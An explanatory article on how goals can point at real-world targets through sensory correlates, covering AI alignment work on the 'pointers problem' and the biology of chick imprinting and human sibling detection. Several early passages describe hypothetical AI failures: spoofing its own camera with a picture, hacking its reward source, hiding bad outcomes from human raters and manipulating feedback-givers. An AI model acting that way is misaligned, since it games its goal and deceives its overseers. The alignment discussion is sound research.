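# Learned pointers: how a goal can aim at things in the world through sensory correlates

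## How a goal can aim at something the senses only hint at

A learned pointer connects a goal to a concept that an agent has formed from its own experience. Animals, people and machines act on goals about things such as a mother, a sibling or a finished job, but they can't sense these things directly. Eyes detect light, noses detect chemicals, and a program in training receives pixels and a score. These signals usually accompany the thing but sometimes occur without it. Neuroscientists study how a goal that comes from a genome can still be about the thing itself, and AI safety researchers study the same question for a goal that comes from a programmer.

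The difficulty is mostly that the goal has to be specified before the learner has the concepts it refers to. A genome is fixed at conception, and a programmer usually writes the reward rule before training begins. The learner forms its concepts later, from experience, and nobody can say in advance where in a brain or a network a given concept will end up. An instruction such as "stay near your mother" therefore has to work in a creature that does not yet have the concept of a mother.

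Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains get their motives, gives a human example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (last revised in 2025). An acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics which implies that she thinks the listener is stupid. The remark stings, and Byrnes attributes the sting to an inborn drive to be liked and admired, with its circuitry in the hypothalamus or brainstem. But the listener understands the remark through neurons firing in the cortex, and those neurons came to represent Rita, politics and conversational hints only through years of learning. The genome cannot simply wire them to the drive, because it has no information about which neurons they will be. If the brain instead learns the connection, it needs a signal that marks the right answers, and the source of that signal still has to be explained. Byrnes treats this as a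 kind of symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols inside a system become connected to what they stand for. He says he has ideas about it but no well-researched answer.

A genome can specify something cruder, such as a circuit that responds to large moving shapes. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, inborn reflexes have to work from birth, before the learning part of the brain has discovered any patterns in the world. This circuit could work that early because it needs no concept of a mother. If the large moving shape near the nest is nearly always the mother, the circuit's firing can pick out the concept of the mother from everything the young animal later learns.

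The *target* of a goal is the thing in the world the goal ought to be about, such as the mother hen. A *correlate* is something detectable that usually accompanies the target, such as movement, a smell or a test score. A *fixed detector* is a simple circuit or program, in place before learning starts, that fires on a correlate. A *world model* is what an agent has learned about how its surroundings work, which it uses to predict and plan. Most quantities in a world model are *latent variables*, which the agent infers from observations but never observes directly, such as the hen behind a succession of brown patches on the retina. A *learned concept* is a latent variable formed from experience, or the pattern of activity that represents it. A *pointer* is whatever connects a goal or a reaction to one learned concept and, through that concept, to the target. *Proxy matching* is a way of making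 pointers that uses a fixed detector's firing to find the learned concept that best matches it, and the agent relies on that concept from then on. A *divergence* is a situation in which the correlate is present without the target, or vice versa.

This assumes that the learner has a world model, and not every system with hidden internal quantities has one. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) classifies AI world models by what their hidden states are for, and requires that the hidden state represent a changing world, not only a changing computation. There is some reason to expect capable agents to meet this requirement. In *General agents need world models* (2025), Richens, Everitt and Abel proved that any agent able to generalise across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from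 the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Their theorem does not show whether such a model has a separate variable for hens.

### A strawberry and a picture of a strawberry

A standard illustration of the machine version of this puzzle comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016). A teacher wants an AI system to do something with strawberries, so she holds objects up to its webcam and labels each one as a strawberry or not. The teacher means the label to apply to the object, which is a short way back in the chain of causes that produced the pixels. The system receives only the pixels and may learn to apply the label to their arrangement instead, since the labelled examples can fit both interpretations equally well. It might then carry out its goal by putting a picture in front of its own webcam, which would not satisfy the goal of a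 system that had learned what the teacher meant.

A *sensory goal* is a goal about what the sensors show, and a *causal goal* is a goal about the things that cause it. Yudkowsky thinks that almost nothing people want from an advanced system would be satisfied by the system arranging to see certain pixels, so safe ways of conveying goals will have to pick them out among the causes of sense data. A weak system that can't make or fetch pictures of strawberries will look for real strawberries whichever kind of goal it has, so you can't tell from its behavior which kind that is. Yudkowsky therefore proposes a toy experiment in which the program can cheat. The program must have a causal model of its surroundings, be able to learn concepts at any level of that model, including sense data, and be able to spoof its senses or make fake objects. It passes if it still pursues the real thing.

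*Goal-concept identification*, an entry on Arbital, a wiki that carried much of this work, treats a concept as anything that sorts states of the world, sharply or fuzzily, into positive and negative instances. A goal concept describes the set of worlds that an agent tries to steer towards. The entry uses the strawberry as a deliberately modest target. It leaves out side effects, the rest of human values and philosophical doubts about what a strawberry is, and requires only a concept that includes edible strawberries and excludes plastic ones.

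One remedy is to compute the goal from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed this to avoid self-delusion, in which an agent whose utility depends on its observations manipulates those observations to raise its utility. The designer specifies what matters, the agent learns a model by acting and observing, and a further step binds the specification to some part of the model. The timing problem returns at the binding step, because the specification was written before the model was learned and, as the paper acknowledges, may not match anything in it.

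Abram Demski, another AI alignment researcher, describes a different but similar-looking fault in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. An agent that predicts its future reward and maximises the prediction has an incentive to hack whatever supplies the reward. An agent that judges each imagined plan with its current utility function lacks that incentive, because tampering with the function later doesn't raise the plan's current score. But a utility function defined over webcam images would still give a high score to a plan that ends with a good photograph.

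### The pointers problem

In the strawberry example, the teacher's idea is clear and the only difficulty is conveying it. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked what the teacher's idea refers to. He imagines an AI system that tries to learn what he wants by having him rank possible worlds from snapshots. In one of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. He would much prefer a world without it, but nobody can examine an entire world, and if the snapshots don't show the killing, he ranks the two worlds about the same. If the snapshots include a few mass graves, probably in pictures of news broadcasts, he ranks that world low. The system may then learn that he objects to genocides in the news, and steer towards worlds where they go unreported.

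So far this is again a sensory goal, with a person's impressions in place of the webcam image. The obvious correction is for the system to serve what people value, not their estimates of it. Wentworth agrees, but asks what the system should do when someone values the happiness of ghosts, which don't exist. Such a person wants the ghosts to be happy and would not settle for a false belief that they are.

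He uses a textbook formal setting, in which an idealised person has a utility function u and a world model made of variables X linked by cause and effect. The person takes the action a that maximises E[u(X) | do(a)], the expected utility if the person does a. Nearly all the variables in X are things the person infers rather than observes, such as trees, cars and other people's moods. Utility is therefore a function of latent variables, and the expectation is only the person's estimate of it. The person may never learn the true value. For example, someone can prefer that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. The model also need not represent all its variables explicitly. It can work like a computer program that calculates a quantity only when needed, so a person can care about strangers without ever thinking of them.

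Behaviour is a poor guide to values of this kind. A person's choices depend on their estimates, so an observer of the choices cannot correct for errors in the estimates. Nor can the observer tell how much the person cares about people whom none of those choices affect. Wentworth also considers asking people to rank the system's possible actions instead of pictures, but people cannot foresee all the effects of an action, their models of the world may be wrong, and those models may leave out some actions, as a premodern thinker's would have left out genetic engineering.

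The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another agent's world model, correspond to the latent variables in this agent's model, if any do, and to say what "correspond" means. *The Pointers Problem*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, describes it as the search for a function f that takes the chair in the model to the chair in reality. Wentworth chose the word "pointers" because latent variables seem to the agent to be real things in the world, though what they point to is an open question.

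Some concepts point to nothing, like that of a ghost or, very likely, a perpetual motion machine. The concept of a tree does point to something, since the pattern recurs in many places, one tree is informative about the next, and an alien with a very different world model could notice this too. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives a mathematical form to the hope that different agents will share such concepts. It starts from an indeterminacy that the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous, which is that two models can make exactly the same predictions with quite different internal structures. It then states simple conditions under which one agent's latent variables are sure to be functions of the other's, and shows that the result survives if the conditions hold only approximately. The theorems assume that both agents already agree in their predictions of the observations, but a person and a much better-informed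 machine often will not. Wentworth sees a dilemma in that case, because a machine that plans with the person's world model takes over the person's errors, while the machine's own model may not contain the things the person cares about.

Wentworth took the name "pointers problem" from Demski's posts, and Demski later separated several problems that go by it. The first is that people lack the processing power to evaluate their own values over a whole world, so someone has to say what it would mean to evaluate them better. The second is that a system might aim to cooperate with human goals while knowing little about them, so its designer needs a compact way of referring to those goals. The third is that too many utility functions fit the same human behaviour, and a preference for simple ones does not remove the wrong ones, including some with the sign reversed. The fourth, which is the main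 subject of Wentworth's post, is that the person's model and the machine's may contain different things. The fifth is that a system that takes its feedback too literally may interfere with the feedback or manipulate the people who give it. All of these problems matter because of Goodhart's law, here the claim that hard optimisation of an approximate measure of value usually ends badly, so a goal that is only close to the right one is not good enough.

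Demski's example of mismatched models is more useful than the ghosts, since nobody will say that the problem goes away once people learn the truth. Many psychologists regard depression as a set of phenomena that reinforce one another, with no single hidden cause. Suppose a machine models all those links in detail and therefore has no variable for depression, while the people it works for can only think in terms of depression and want to be rid of it. The machine should not aim to convince them that depression is gone, and it would waste its knowledge if it fell back on their cruder model. Demski proposes that the machine use models which, by people's own standards, track the thing they care about. The test would be whether the machine's estimate correlates with the true state, as people conceive of it, rather than with their estimate, which the machine could match by fooling them.

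A genome is in one respect worse placed than any of these people, because it has no concept of a mother to translate, only a circuit that fires or stays silent. Present-day language models, by contrast, have read a great deal about strawberries and depression and can discuss both sensibly. But *Alignment By Default* (2020), also by Wentworth, argues that the hard part is pointing to a concept, not learning it. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest contains everything there is to know about trees, but anyone who wanted to use trees as a goal would still have to specify where in the simulation they are. Trained neural networks make this easier, because a single unit or a simple direction in their activity often responds to trees, but something still has to connect the goal to that concept rather than a similar one.

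### An invented count of hens

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a chick has a fixed detector for large moving things. Over 1,000 observations, the detector fires when a moving hen is in view (850 times) and when a keeper walks past (10 times). It is silent when the hen sits still (50 times) and when the nest is empty (90 times). The chick has also formed three accurate concepts: "large moving thing", "any animal" (which includes the keeper) and "hen". Proxy matching selects the concept that agrees with the detector most often, where a concept agrees if its object is present when the detector fires or absent when it is silent.

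"Large moving thing" matches the detector in all 1,000 cases, because that is what the detector responds to. "Any animal" is wrong for the 50 still hens and scores 950. "Hen" is wrong for the still hens and the 10 keepers, and scores 940. Ranked by fit alone, the correlate, "large moving thing", therefore comes first and the target, "hen", comes last.

| Concept | Agrees with the detector | The same, with 10 more empty nests in place of the keeper | Agrees with the presence of a hen |
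|---|---|---|---|
| Large moving thing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 940 |
| Any animal | 950 | 950 | 990 |
| Hen | 940 | 950 | 1,000 |

The last column is the one that matters to the chick, but the matching process has no access to it, and its order is the reverse of the first column's. More observations of the same kind would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. Yudkowsky argues in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016) that several concepts may separate the same training data, and that those closer to the signal in the chain of causes separate it better because they also account for the signal's mistakes. Here, "large moving thing" fully explains the 10 firings at a keeper, which "hen" does not explain. If the signal is a human label, whatever causes the label becomes a candidate for the goal.

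Without the keeper, "hen" and "any animal" tie at 950, and nothing in the chick's experience distinguishes them. A pointer to either would work equally well as long as no other animal comes near the nest.

Suppose the keeper comes so often that he causes half of all firings. In every 1,000 firings, a chick whose pointer goes to "large moving thing" follows him 500 times. So does a chick with a pointer to "any animal", even if that pointer fitted exactly as well as "hen" when there was no keeper in the nest. A chick with a pointer to "hen" follows the hen 500 times and never follows the keeper. Only the chick that follows large moving things loses the hen when she sits still. In the original observations, the keeper accounted for 10 of 860 firings, a little over 1%, so hardly anyone watching the chicks then could have told a good pointer from a bad one.

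### What could tip the choice towards the target

The result depends partly on which concepts the learner has. In the invented example, "large moving thing" beat "hen" because the chick had a concept of large moving things, which it might not have formed. That concept predicts little, whereas "hen" helps predict warmth, food and what the brown shape will do next. *Alignment By Default* calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarises whatever about a thing is relevant far away from it, and argues that systems trained to predict will tend to form such concepts. That would leave fewer concepts competing with "hen", but some could still beat it. "Any animal", for example, is a natural concept and beats "hen" by 10 cases. A learner that can observe its own detector's output also has the correlate available as a concept, whatever other concepts it has formed.

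Timing also matters. After only 20 observations at the invented rates, "hen" would on average have 1.2 disagreements with the detector, "any animal" 1.0 and "large moving thing" none. Differences this small are easy to overcome if the learner has another reason to use "hen", such as already having the concept in a form that is simple to read off. After 1,000 observations, "hen" would on average have 60 more disagreements than "large moving thing" and 10 more than "any animal". Wentworth describes a similar window for AI training, in which the data are good enough for the system to find the intended concept but too noisy for it to work out what process really generates them. He grants that the window may not exist, and in 2020 he gave this path a 10 to 20% chance, on the assumption that the system already had a simple representation of human values. If the link is made too early, the learner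 has not yet formed the concept of a hen. A link made at the right time may still fail later if the learner's world model changes.

Several independent signals can identify a target that one signal cannot, though it may take more of them than one would guess. Suppose the chick has a second fixed detector, for clucking, that, generously, fires exactly when a hen is present. The three concepts then tie, each agreeing with the two detectors 1,940 times out of 2,000. A third detector of the same quality, perhaps for warmth, puts "hen" ahead with 2,940 out of 3,000, against 2,930 for "any animal" and 2,880 for "large moving thing". The detectors need to err on different occasions, because a second movement detector would have repeated the mistakes of the first.

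Finally, the learner may observe divergences. In the count, these worked against the target. The 10 keeper cases broke the tie against "hen" because the detector fired at the keeper, so matching counted the keeper as a correct instance. A divergence helps the target only if something other than the original detector affects how it is counted, as when the keeper turns out to give no warmth. Real chicks face the same choice within days of hatching, so they are a good test of how much of this holds outside an invented nest.

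## How a newly hatched chick finds its mother

Chicks can walk on the day they hatch, and they can die if they wander away from the adults that protect them. They stay close because of filial imprinting, a form of learning in which a young animal gets to know a particular companion, usually its mother, and then prefers her to strangers. The chick learns this by spending enough time near her, without needing a reward. Most laboratory work uses domestic chicks because experimenters can hatch them in the dark and control everything they see afterwards.

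### What a chick likes before it has seen anything

A chick that hatches in darkness has never seen a hen, so any preference for hens at first sight must be inborn. *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* (Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara, 2019) summarises choice tests that Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn ran on such chicks in the 1980s. The chicks approached a stuffed junglefowl, the wild relative of the domestic hen, more than artificial objects such as an illuminated red box. Johnson and Horn then altered the stuffed bird to find out what attracted them. The chicks showed no preference between the whole hen and a hen's head mounted on a box, or a hen with its main parts in the wrong places but its head and neck intact. They did prefer the whole hen to a "texture hen", a box covered with small pieces of hen skin in random order, which had the right colours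 and feathers but no head. Johnson and Horn concluded that the chicks were responding to the features of the head and neck. The chicks also showed no preference between the hen and a stuffed duck or a polecat, which is a predator.

A chick may fail to choose between two objects because it likes both equally or because the test is too weak to reveal a preference. Rosa-Salva and colleagues therefore tested whether chicks prefer stuffed animals with a visible head to those without one. They put each chick, about 48 hours after it hatched, in a running wheel between two stuffed animals and measured how far it ran towards each in 30 minutes. In a repeat of the original test, ten of 12 chicks ran further towards the whole hen than towards the texture hen, one did the opposite, and one ran equally far towards both. On average, the chicks did 63% of their running towards the whole hen, so the preference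 is real but modest. Eleven other chicks preferred a duck with its wings covered to a duck with its head covered, so the preference extends to other birds. Fourteen chicks showed no such preference with polecats. The inborn preference may therefore be more selective than Johnson and Horn thought, although a test on 14 chicks could easily miss a weak effect.

Chicks also have inborn preferences about colour and movement. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* lists preferences for red, which is prominent on a hen's head, for things that move by themselves, for face-like patterns, and for "biological motion", the movement typical of a living animal. Chicks prefer biological motion even when they see only moving points of light. *Imprintability of Newly Hatched Domestic Chicks on an Artificial Object* describes runway experiments in which movement and sound did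 the most to make chicks approach an object. So a real chick has several crude detectors, while the chick in the invented hen count had one. Having several should help, because one detector can sometimes rule out what another wrongly accepts. A red box, for example, has the right colour but no face. However, a cat has a face and moves like an animal, and Rosa-Salva and colleagues note that inexperienced chicks are attracted to a cat's way of walking and to human faces.

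The preference for the stuffed hen appears only if something stimulates the chick about a day after hatching. Almost any stimulation works, including handling or noise. Rosa-Salva and colleagues played rhythmic music to their chicks in the dark, in four 45-minute sessions. Music contains no information about what a hen looks like, so it must have activated a preference whose content was already there.

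### How it learns one particular hen

A chick's liking for heads and movement can lead it to a hen, but doesn't help it tell its mother from the hen next to her. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) describes how the chick learns the difference through experience. At first the chick approaches the object it is exposed to. Soon afterwards it prefers things slightly different from that object, and with more exposure it comes to prefer the object itself, strongly and persistently. Patrick Bateson modelled this as two preferences, one for the familiar and one for the slightly new, that grow at different rates. The temporary preference for novelty is probably useful, because a hen looks slightly new when seen from a new angle, and a chick that seeks out such views learns more about her.

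The chick also has to learn that all these views belong to the same hen. In one experiment, chicks saw two views of a model hen, which alternated quickly for some chicks and slowly for others. The experimenters then rewarded the chicks with gentle heat for approaching one of the views. Those that had seen the quick alternation took longer to learn the difference, as expected if they had come to treat the two views as one thing. After four 50-minute sessions with a stuffed junglefowl, chicks can tell it from another junglefowl with similar plumage.

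Chicks can recognise an object even from angles they have never seen. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2013 experiment in which chicks spent their first week alone with a single object on a screen. The object rocked back and forth every six seconds, showing only a 60-degree range of views. In the second week, the chicks could choose between this object, usually from a new angle, and an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour at the familiar angle. On most trials, the unfamiliar object was the closer pixel-by-pixel match to what the chicks had seen. Even so, 87% of the chicks reliably spent more time with their own object. A chick with a purely sensory goal, such as seeing certain pixels again, would usually have gone to the other screen, so these chicks had a pointer to something behind the views.

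What a young bird imprints on can be fairly abstract. Ducklings that had imprinted on a pair of objects with the same shape later preferred a pair with matching shapes to a pair with different shapes, even though all of these objects were new to them. A chick may still have no concept of a mother, only a concept of the particular object it imprinted on, which is enough as long as that object is its mother.

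### When the learning stops, and whether it can be undone

Imprinting takes place during a sensitive period, a stretch of early life when experience has an unusually strong effect. In chicks it covers the first few days after hatching. Thyroid hormones are essential to it, but an extra dose can't extend it beyond about ten days, so something else must also help to end it. One candidate is GABA, a chemical that neurons use to inhibit one another. According to McCabe, researchers extended the sensitive period by injecting chicks on the fourth day with drugs that stimulate one kind of GABA receptor and block another. On the first day, drugs with the opposite effects suppressed imprinting.

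McCabe reports an experiment in which later experience could weaken imprinting if the initial training was short, although textbook accounts often call imprinting permanent and *Parental behavior and newborn attachment in birds* still describes it as irreversible. Chicks spent either 15 or 60 minutes with a rotating red box or a rotating blue cylinder. The next day, half of each group spent 30 minutes with the object they had not seen before. Without this second exposure, both training times produced about the same preference. The second exposure significantly weakened the preference of the chicks trained for 15 minutes, but not of those trained for an hour. So the preference forms quickly but takes longer to become resistant to change, and a simple preference test doesn't detect that later development.

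Longer experience with other chicks can also weaken an attachment to an artificial object, and so can disturbed sleep after training. In another experiment that McCabe describes, chicks trained for two hours and then either rested in the dark or had their sleep interrupted every half hour for six hours. About 20 hours after training began, the rested chicks scored 85 on a scale where 50 means no preference and 100 means the chick approaches only the familiar object. The disturbed chicks scored 56, although they had a chance to rest later. An imprint therefore depends partly on what happens in the hours after the chick first sees the object.

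### Two systems in the chick's brain

Brain lesions give the best evidence that the inborn preferences and the learned one are separate. The intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM), a small region of the chick forebrain, stores information about the imprinted object. Chicks that lose the IMM on both sides before training do not imprint and can't learn to recognise an individual junglefowl. But they keep their inborn preference for hen-like objects, and *Visual Imprinting in Birds* notes that researchers first discovered that preference because it survived these lesions. Similarly, the nerve poison DSP4 leaves the inborn preference intact when injected at a dose that impairs imprinting.

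These results support the two-process theory of imprinting, in which inborn preferences make the chick look at and approach an animal, and a separate learning process then records the features of whatever the chick is near. Mark Johnson later helped develop a similar theory of how human babies learn faces, with an inborn process called Conspec that directs attention to faces and a learning process called Conlern.

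The learning process is much less selective than the inborn preferences. Chicks imprint on plastic cylinders and on shapes on computer monitors (Lemaire, Rucco and colleagues, 2021, *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*), and 15 minutes of exposure can be enough. Young spiny mice exposed to the smell of cinnamon or cumin then prefer it for up to ten days. Konrad Lorenz, who made imprinting famous, had goslings that followed him as if he were their mother.

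Choice tests show that chicks can tell a hen from a worse match before they have learned anything, even though young birds will imprint on a box or a man. In a choice test, a chick can compare a hen with another object, while most imprinting experiments offer only one object. Imprinting on a box therefore shows mainly that a chick will attach itself to the best thing available, even if that is a poor match. In a nest, the best thing available is nearly always the mother, so inborn preferences that merely favour her over other objects may be all the chick needs.

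### Proxy matching as a general version of imprinting

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, proposed that imprinting is a case of proxy matching, which he regards as a general way for genomes to attach drives to learned concepts. He places the fixed detector in an evolutionarily old part of the brain and the concept of the mother in a newer part that learns. Because the two tend to be active at the same time during a critical phase, the brain can find the concept and connect the urge to follow to it. The concept is more accurate than the detector and gradually replaces it. The detector only has to fit the mother better than it fits the other things the chick could learn to follow at that age.

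Cannell thinks the same method could attach human drives to much more complicated ideas. For chicks, his account predicts that almost anything large that moves and stays nearby, such as a person or a glider, can wrongly trigger the detector early on. Once the link has formed, the chick should follow only its real parents or a very good imitation of them.

The simplest way to build such a link is to treat the detector's firing as a label and train the learner to predict it. Cannell doubts that this would be enough, because the learner may pick up the detector's mistakes, as in the invented hen count. He suggests that the brain also requires whatever triggers the reaction to resemble the things the learner met during the critical phase. An animal that learned only from real cats would then reject a stuffed toy that a crude cat detector would have accepted. This would protect a chick against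 a keeper who first turns up when the chick is three weeks old, but not against one who came every day from the start.

Some of Cannell's steps fit the biology well. Chicks have crude preferences before they have learned anything about hens, and they learn a more precise concept during a limited period. But the details differ from his sketch. Chicks have several inborn preferences, for heads and faces as well as for movement, and at least one of these needs a trigger. Their location in the brain is also uncertain. One possible site is the tectum, an old part of the brain that processes vision, and some researchers have suggested a similar region for the human baby's attraction to faces. However, *Visual Imprinting in Birds* describes a comparison in which chicks that preferred a model junglefowl and chicks that preferred a scrambled one had similar levels in the tectum of a protein that marks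 recent neural activity. The study of imprinting memory by functional MRI links the preference for motion to the lateral septum, part of a network of areas involved in social behaviour.

The central step, in which the detector's firing selects a concept, is conjecture, but two findings are consistent with it. Lemaire and colleagues note that chicks imprint more strongly on objects they are already inclined to approach. And researchers often play a hen's call while a chick looks at a box, because the call helps the chick learn what the box looks like, even when the chick is later tested in silence. A sound that usually comes from a mother thus helps attach the chick to whatever it sees at the time, which is how proxy matching should work.

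But the two-process theory explains both findings without any matching. A chick may learn more about an object it likes because it looks at it for longer, and a call may just make the chick more alert. Another result doesn't seem to require a detector. Researchers stimulated the IMM electrically for five hours, with either 1.5 or 4.5 bursts of pulses a second, and then let the chicks choose between two lights flashing at those rates. The chicks went to the light that flashed at the rate of their own stimulation. They had learned to like that rhythm without any hen-like object to set off a detector. Perhaps anything that leaves a strong enough trace in the IMM during the sensitive period becomes attractive. In that case the inborn preferences influence the choice indirectly, by affecting what the chick looks at.

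An experimenter could separate the two ideas by showing chicks two objects for the same time and at the same distance, and activating the inborn detector only while one of them is in view. The chicks should attach themselves to that object if the detector's signal determines their choice, and should like both about equally if exposure does. The experimenter would have to ensure that the chicks paid equal attention to both objects, and would need a way to activate the detector directly, though so far there are only candidate brain regions to try.

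Cannell's last step, in which the learned concept replaces the detector, is also unproven. The learned preference comes to guide what the chick does, but nobody has shown that the inborn preferences then stop having an effect, and lesions made before training can't settle this. A pointer linked to particular IMM neurons in the first hour would also have to keep working, or form again, as the memory changes. McCabe describes how the number of IMM neurons that respond to the imprinted object rises in the first hours, then falls, and reaches about three times its original level a day later. The memory also spreads to another part of the brain, which researchers haven't identified.

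### Artificial agents that imprint without a mother detector

A group at Indiana University has offered a different explanation, in which the learner starts with no information about mothers at all. Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, built simulated birds that see through a camera and learn by reinforcement, which means that they try out actions and repeat those that bring reward. The only positive reward was for curiosity. Each agent had a world model that predicted what it would see next, and its reward at each step was

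R = R_m + R_c,

where R_m is a small penalty for moving and R_c grows with the error in the prediction. The agents therefore learned to seek out whatever they could not yet predict. In a mostly empty room, that was usually another agent.

Ten agents that trained together in a plain white room formed tight groups. Their average distance to the nearest neighbour was 22% of what random positions would give. When the researchers repeated the experiment in a landscape with grass and trees, agents raised together also grouped, at 40% of the random distance, but agents raised alone ignored one another. Agents with very weak curiosity did not group either. In the experiment closest to imprinting, each agent grew up alone with one object that moved at random, then had to choose between this object and a copy with a different colour or shape. The agents spent more than half their time with the familiar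 object in every version of the test. *Imprinting in Autonomous Artificial Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a workshop paper by the same researchers, reports similar results.

Curiosity produced a preference for the familiar because the researchers switched off all learning before the test. During training, the moving object was the hardest thing to predict, so the agent learned to approach it. Once its network was frozen, the agent kept approaching the object although nothing rewarded this any longer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that without such a cut-off the agents would keep looking for unpredictable things. They compare the cut-off to the sensitive period in animals.

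Pak and colleagues built a virtual copy of the chambers from the 2013 experiment and raised 312 agents in it, using three kinds of curiosity reward, to compare them with chicks. Given a choice between the familiar object and a blank screen, chicks spent 88% of their time by the object and agents 59%. All the chicks imprinted, compared with 37% of the agents. In the harder test with new angles, 87% of the chicks recognised their object, compared with 5% of the agents, and 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object that matched the training images more closely. These agents had small networks, so better agents might do better. But the object rocked in a regular rhythm, which gives a curious agent little reason to keep watching, and the chicks still imprinted on it.

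The approach worked better for fish. McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024), in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, raised simulated fish in groups of one colour and then let them choose between fish of that colour and fish of another. Most spent almost all their time with the familiar colour, whereas real zebrafish in a similar experiment spent about 62% of theirs. Simulated fish raised alone showed little or no preference. McGraw and colleagues conclude that social behaviour need not depend on a specially evolved mechanism, because general learning in the company of others is enough.

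Their agents do have something that works like a fixed detector, though. The designers build in a prediction-error signal before learning starts, and it picks out companions because they are usually the least predictable things around. The agents have no detector for anything specific to a hen, such as a head. They may also lack a pointer in the sense of a link to a concept in the world model. In Lee and colleagues' agents, the network that chooses actions processes the raw image through its own layers and receives only a reward from the world model. Such an agent could learn a habit of approaching a certain kind of image without ever connecting a goal to a concept.

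### Evidence that separates the two explanations

Chicks that have never seen anything already distinguish a hen from a box covered in pieces of hen. An untrained network with random connections has no reason to do this, so curiosity alone can't explain the chicks' behavior. Chicks may have other built-in biases. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) reports that newborn chicks kept treating hidden objects as still existing even after experience contradicted this. Expecting objects to last would make it easier to form a concept of a hen, with or without a mother detector. But these findings don't prove that imprinting depends on the inborn preference for hens, since chicks also imprint on objects without heads.

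The order of events in the chick gives a more direct test. A curious agent prefers the familiar object only because its learning has stopped. Chicks prefer the familiar object after 15 minutes of training, but they are still learning the next day. In the experiment with the red box and the blue cylinder, half an hour with a new object on that second day weakened the preference. More training also made the preference more secure, at an age when a purely curious chick should have been getting bored. Bateson's early phase of interest in slight novelty looks like curiosity, which may help chicks explore their mother from all sides, but curiosity doesn't explain why they then stay with her.

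An experiment could also test the two explanations against each other by raising chicks with a hen-like object that moves completely regularly and a plain box that moves unpredictably. The chicks should attach themselves to the box if curiosity drives imprinting, and to the hen if inborn preferences do. The box's movement might also attract the chicks through those preferences, so both objects would have to look equally alive to a newly hatched chick. A similar experiment on chicks without the inborn preference would show how much it contributes. The preference for the stuffed hen doesn't appear in chicks left undisturbed in the dark, but taking them out for the experiment is enough to bring it on.

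## How people recognise their siblings

People can't see genetic relatedness the way a chick can see the hen it follows. Yet most people help a brother or sister more readily than a friend, and find the idea of sex with a sibling disgusting. Evolutionary biologists can explain both reactions. Genes that make someone help close relatives can spread because those relatives are likely to carry the same genes. Avoiding sex with close relatives is useful because the children of such pairs more often inherit two copies of a harmful gene, and so tend to be less healthy. Both reactions require the brain to have some way of telling who is a relative.

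Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, argue that people can't learn from scratch who their siblings are, because a child could find out which features indicate a sibling only if it already knew who its siblings were. The genome therefore has to specify cues that reliably accompanied siblings among our ancestors, and they propose two. The first is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn. A younger child can't use this cue to identify older siblings, because it wasn't alive when they were born, so it relies on the second, the number of years the two children live together while their parents look after them.

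In their model, the brain combines these signals into a *kinship index*, an estimate of how closely related each familiar person is. This index affects how much one helps that person and how strongly one rejects sex with them. The target is a genetic sibling, and the two signals are its correlates. The index is attached to the learned concept of one particular person, much as a chick's preference is attached to one particular hen, so the model doesn't need a general concept of a sibling. The detector for the first signal can't be as simple as one for large moving shapes, because it works only in a child who already recognises its mother. One learned pointer therefore has to be in place before the next can form.

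### A survey of brothers and sisters

Lieberman and colleagues tested the model with questionnaires from more than 600 people, most aged around 20. To measure helping, they asked 154 people how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. The answers covered 287 pairs of siblings.

The researchers measured aversion in three ways. First, people rated their disgust at kissing or having sex with a sibling, but nearly all the women gave the highest rating, so only the men's answers were useful. Second, people ranked several acts by how disgusting they were, including a sexual act with a sibling. Third, people ranked 19 misdeeds by how wrong they were, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister they didn't know, so nobody had to discuss feelings about their own family.

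The researchers counted the mother's care as present if someone had lived with a sibling since the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same biological mother. They did not ask whether people remembered their mother nursing a baby. Only older siblings could meet this condition. The table shows the correlation between years of living together and each measure, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

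| Measure | Without the mother's care as a signal | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Men's disgust ratings | 0.24 | −0.18 |
| Disgust ranking | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Judging sibling incest wrong | 0.38 | −0.01 |

People who had seen their mother care for the baby scored high on helping and aversion however long they had lived with the sibling. For the others, both increased gradually with time together, and the fitted lines suggest that they took 14 to 18 years to reach the same level. The correlations are moderate, and even the largest, 0.41, accounts for only about 17% of the differences in helping.

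Older siblings can have both signals, so the researchers also analysed this group separately. In 128 pairs, the mother's care correlated with helping at 0.32, and at 0.22 after they controlled for years together. The correlation between years together and helping fell from 0.24 to 0.04 when they controlled for the mother's care. So the better signal seems to replace the weaker one.

This is also their main argument for a single index. If each signal acted on helping and aversion directly, having both should produce a larger effect than having one. Instead, the mother's care cancels the effect of years together on both helping and aversion. The argument is reasonable, but people with and without the mother's-care signal also differed in other ways. Everyone with the signal was an older sibling, while most of those without it were younger ones. Only about 26 of the 128 older-sibling pairs lacked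 the signal, and nearly all of these involved a stepsibling or a half-sibling with the same father. The mother's care was therefore closely associated with being a full sibling and being thought of as one. Lieberman and colleagues did control for what people believed about their relatedness, and the mother's care still predicted helping.

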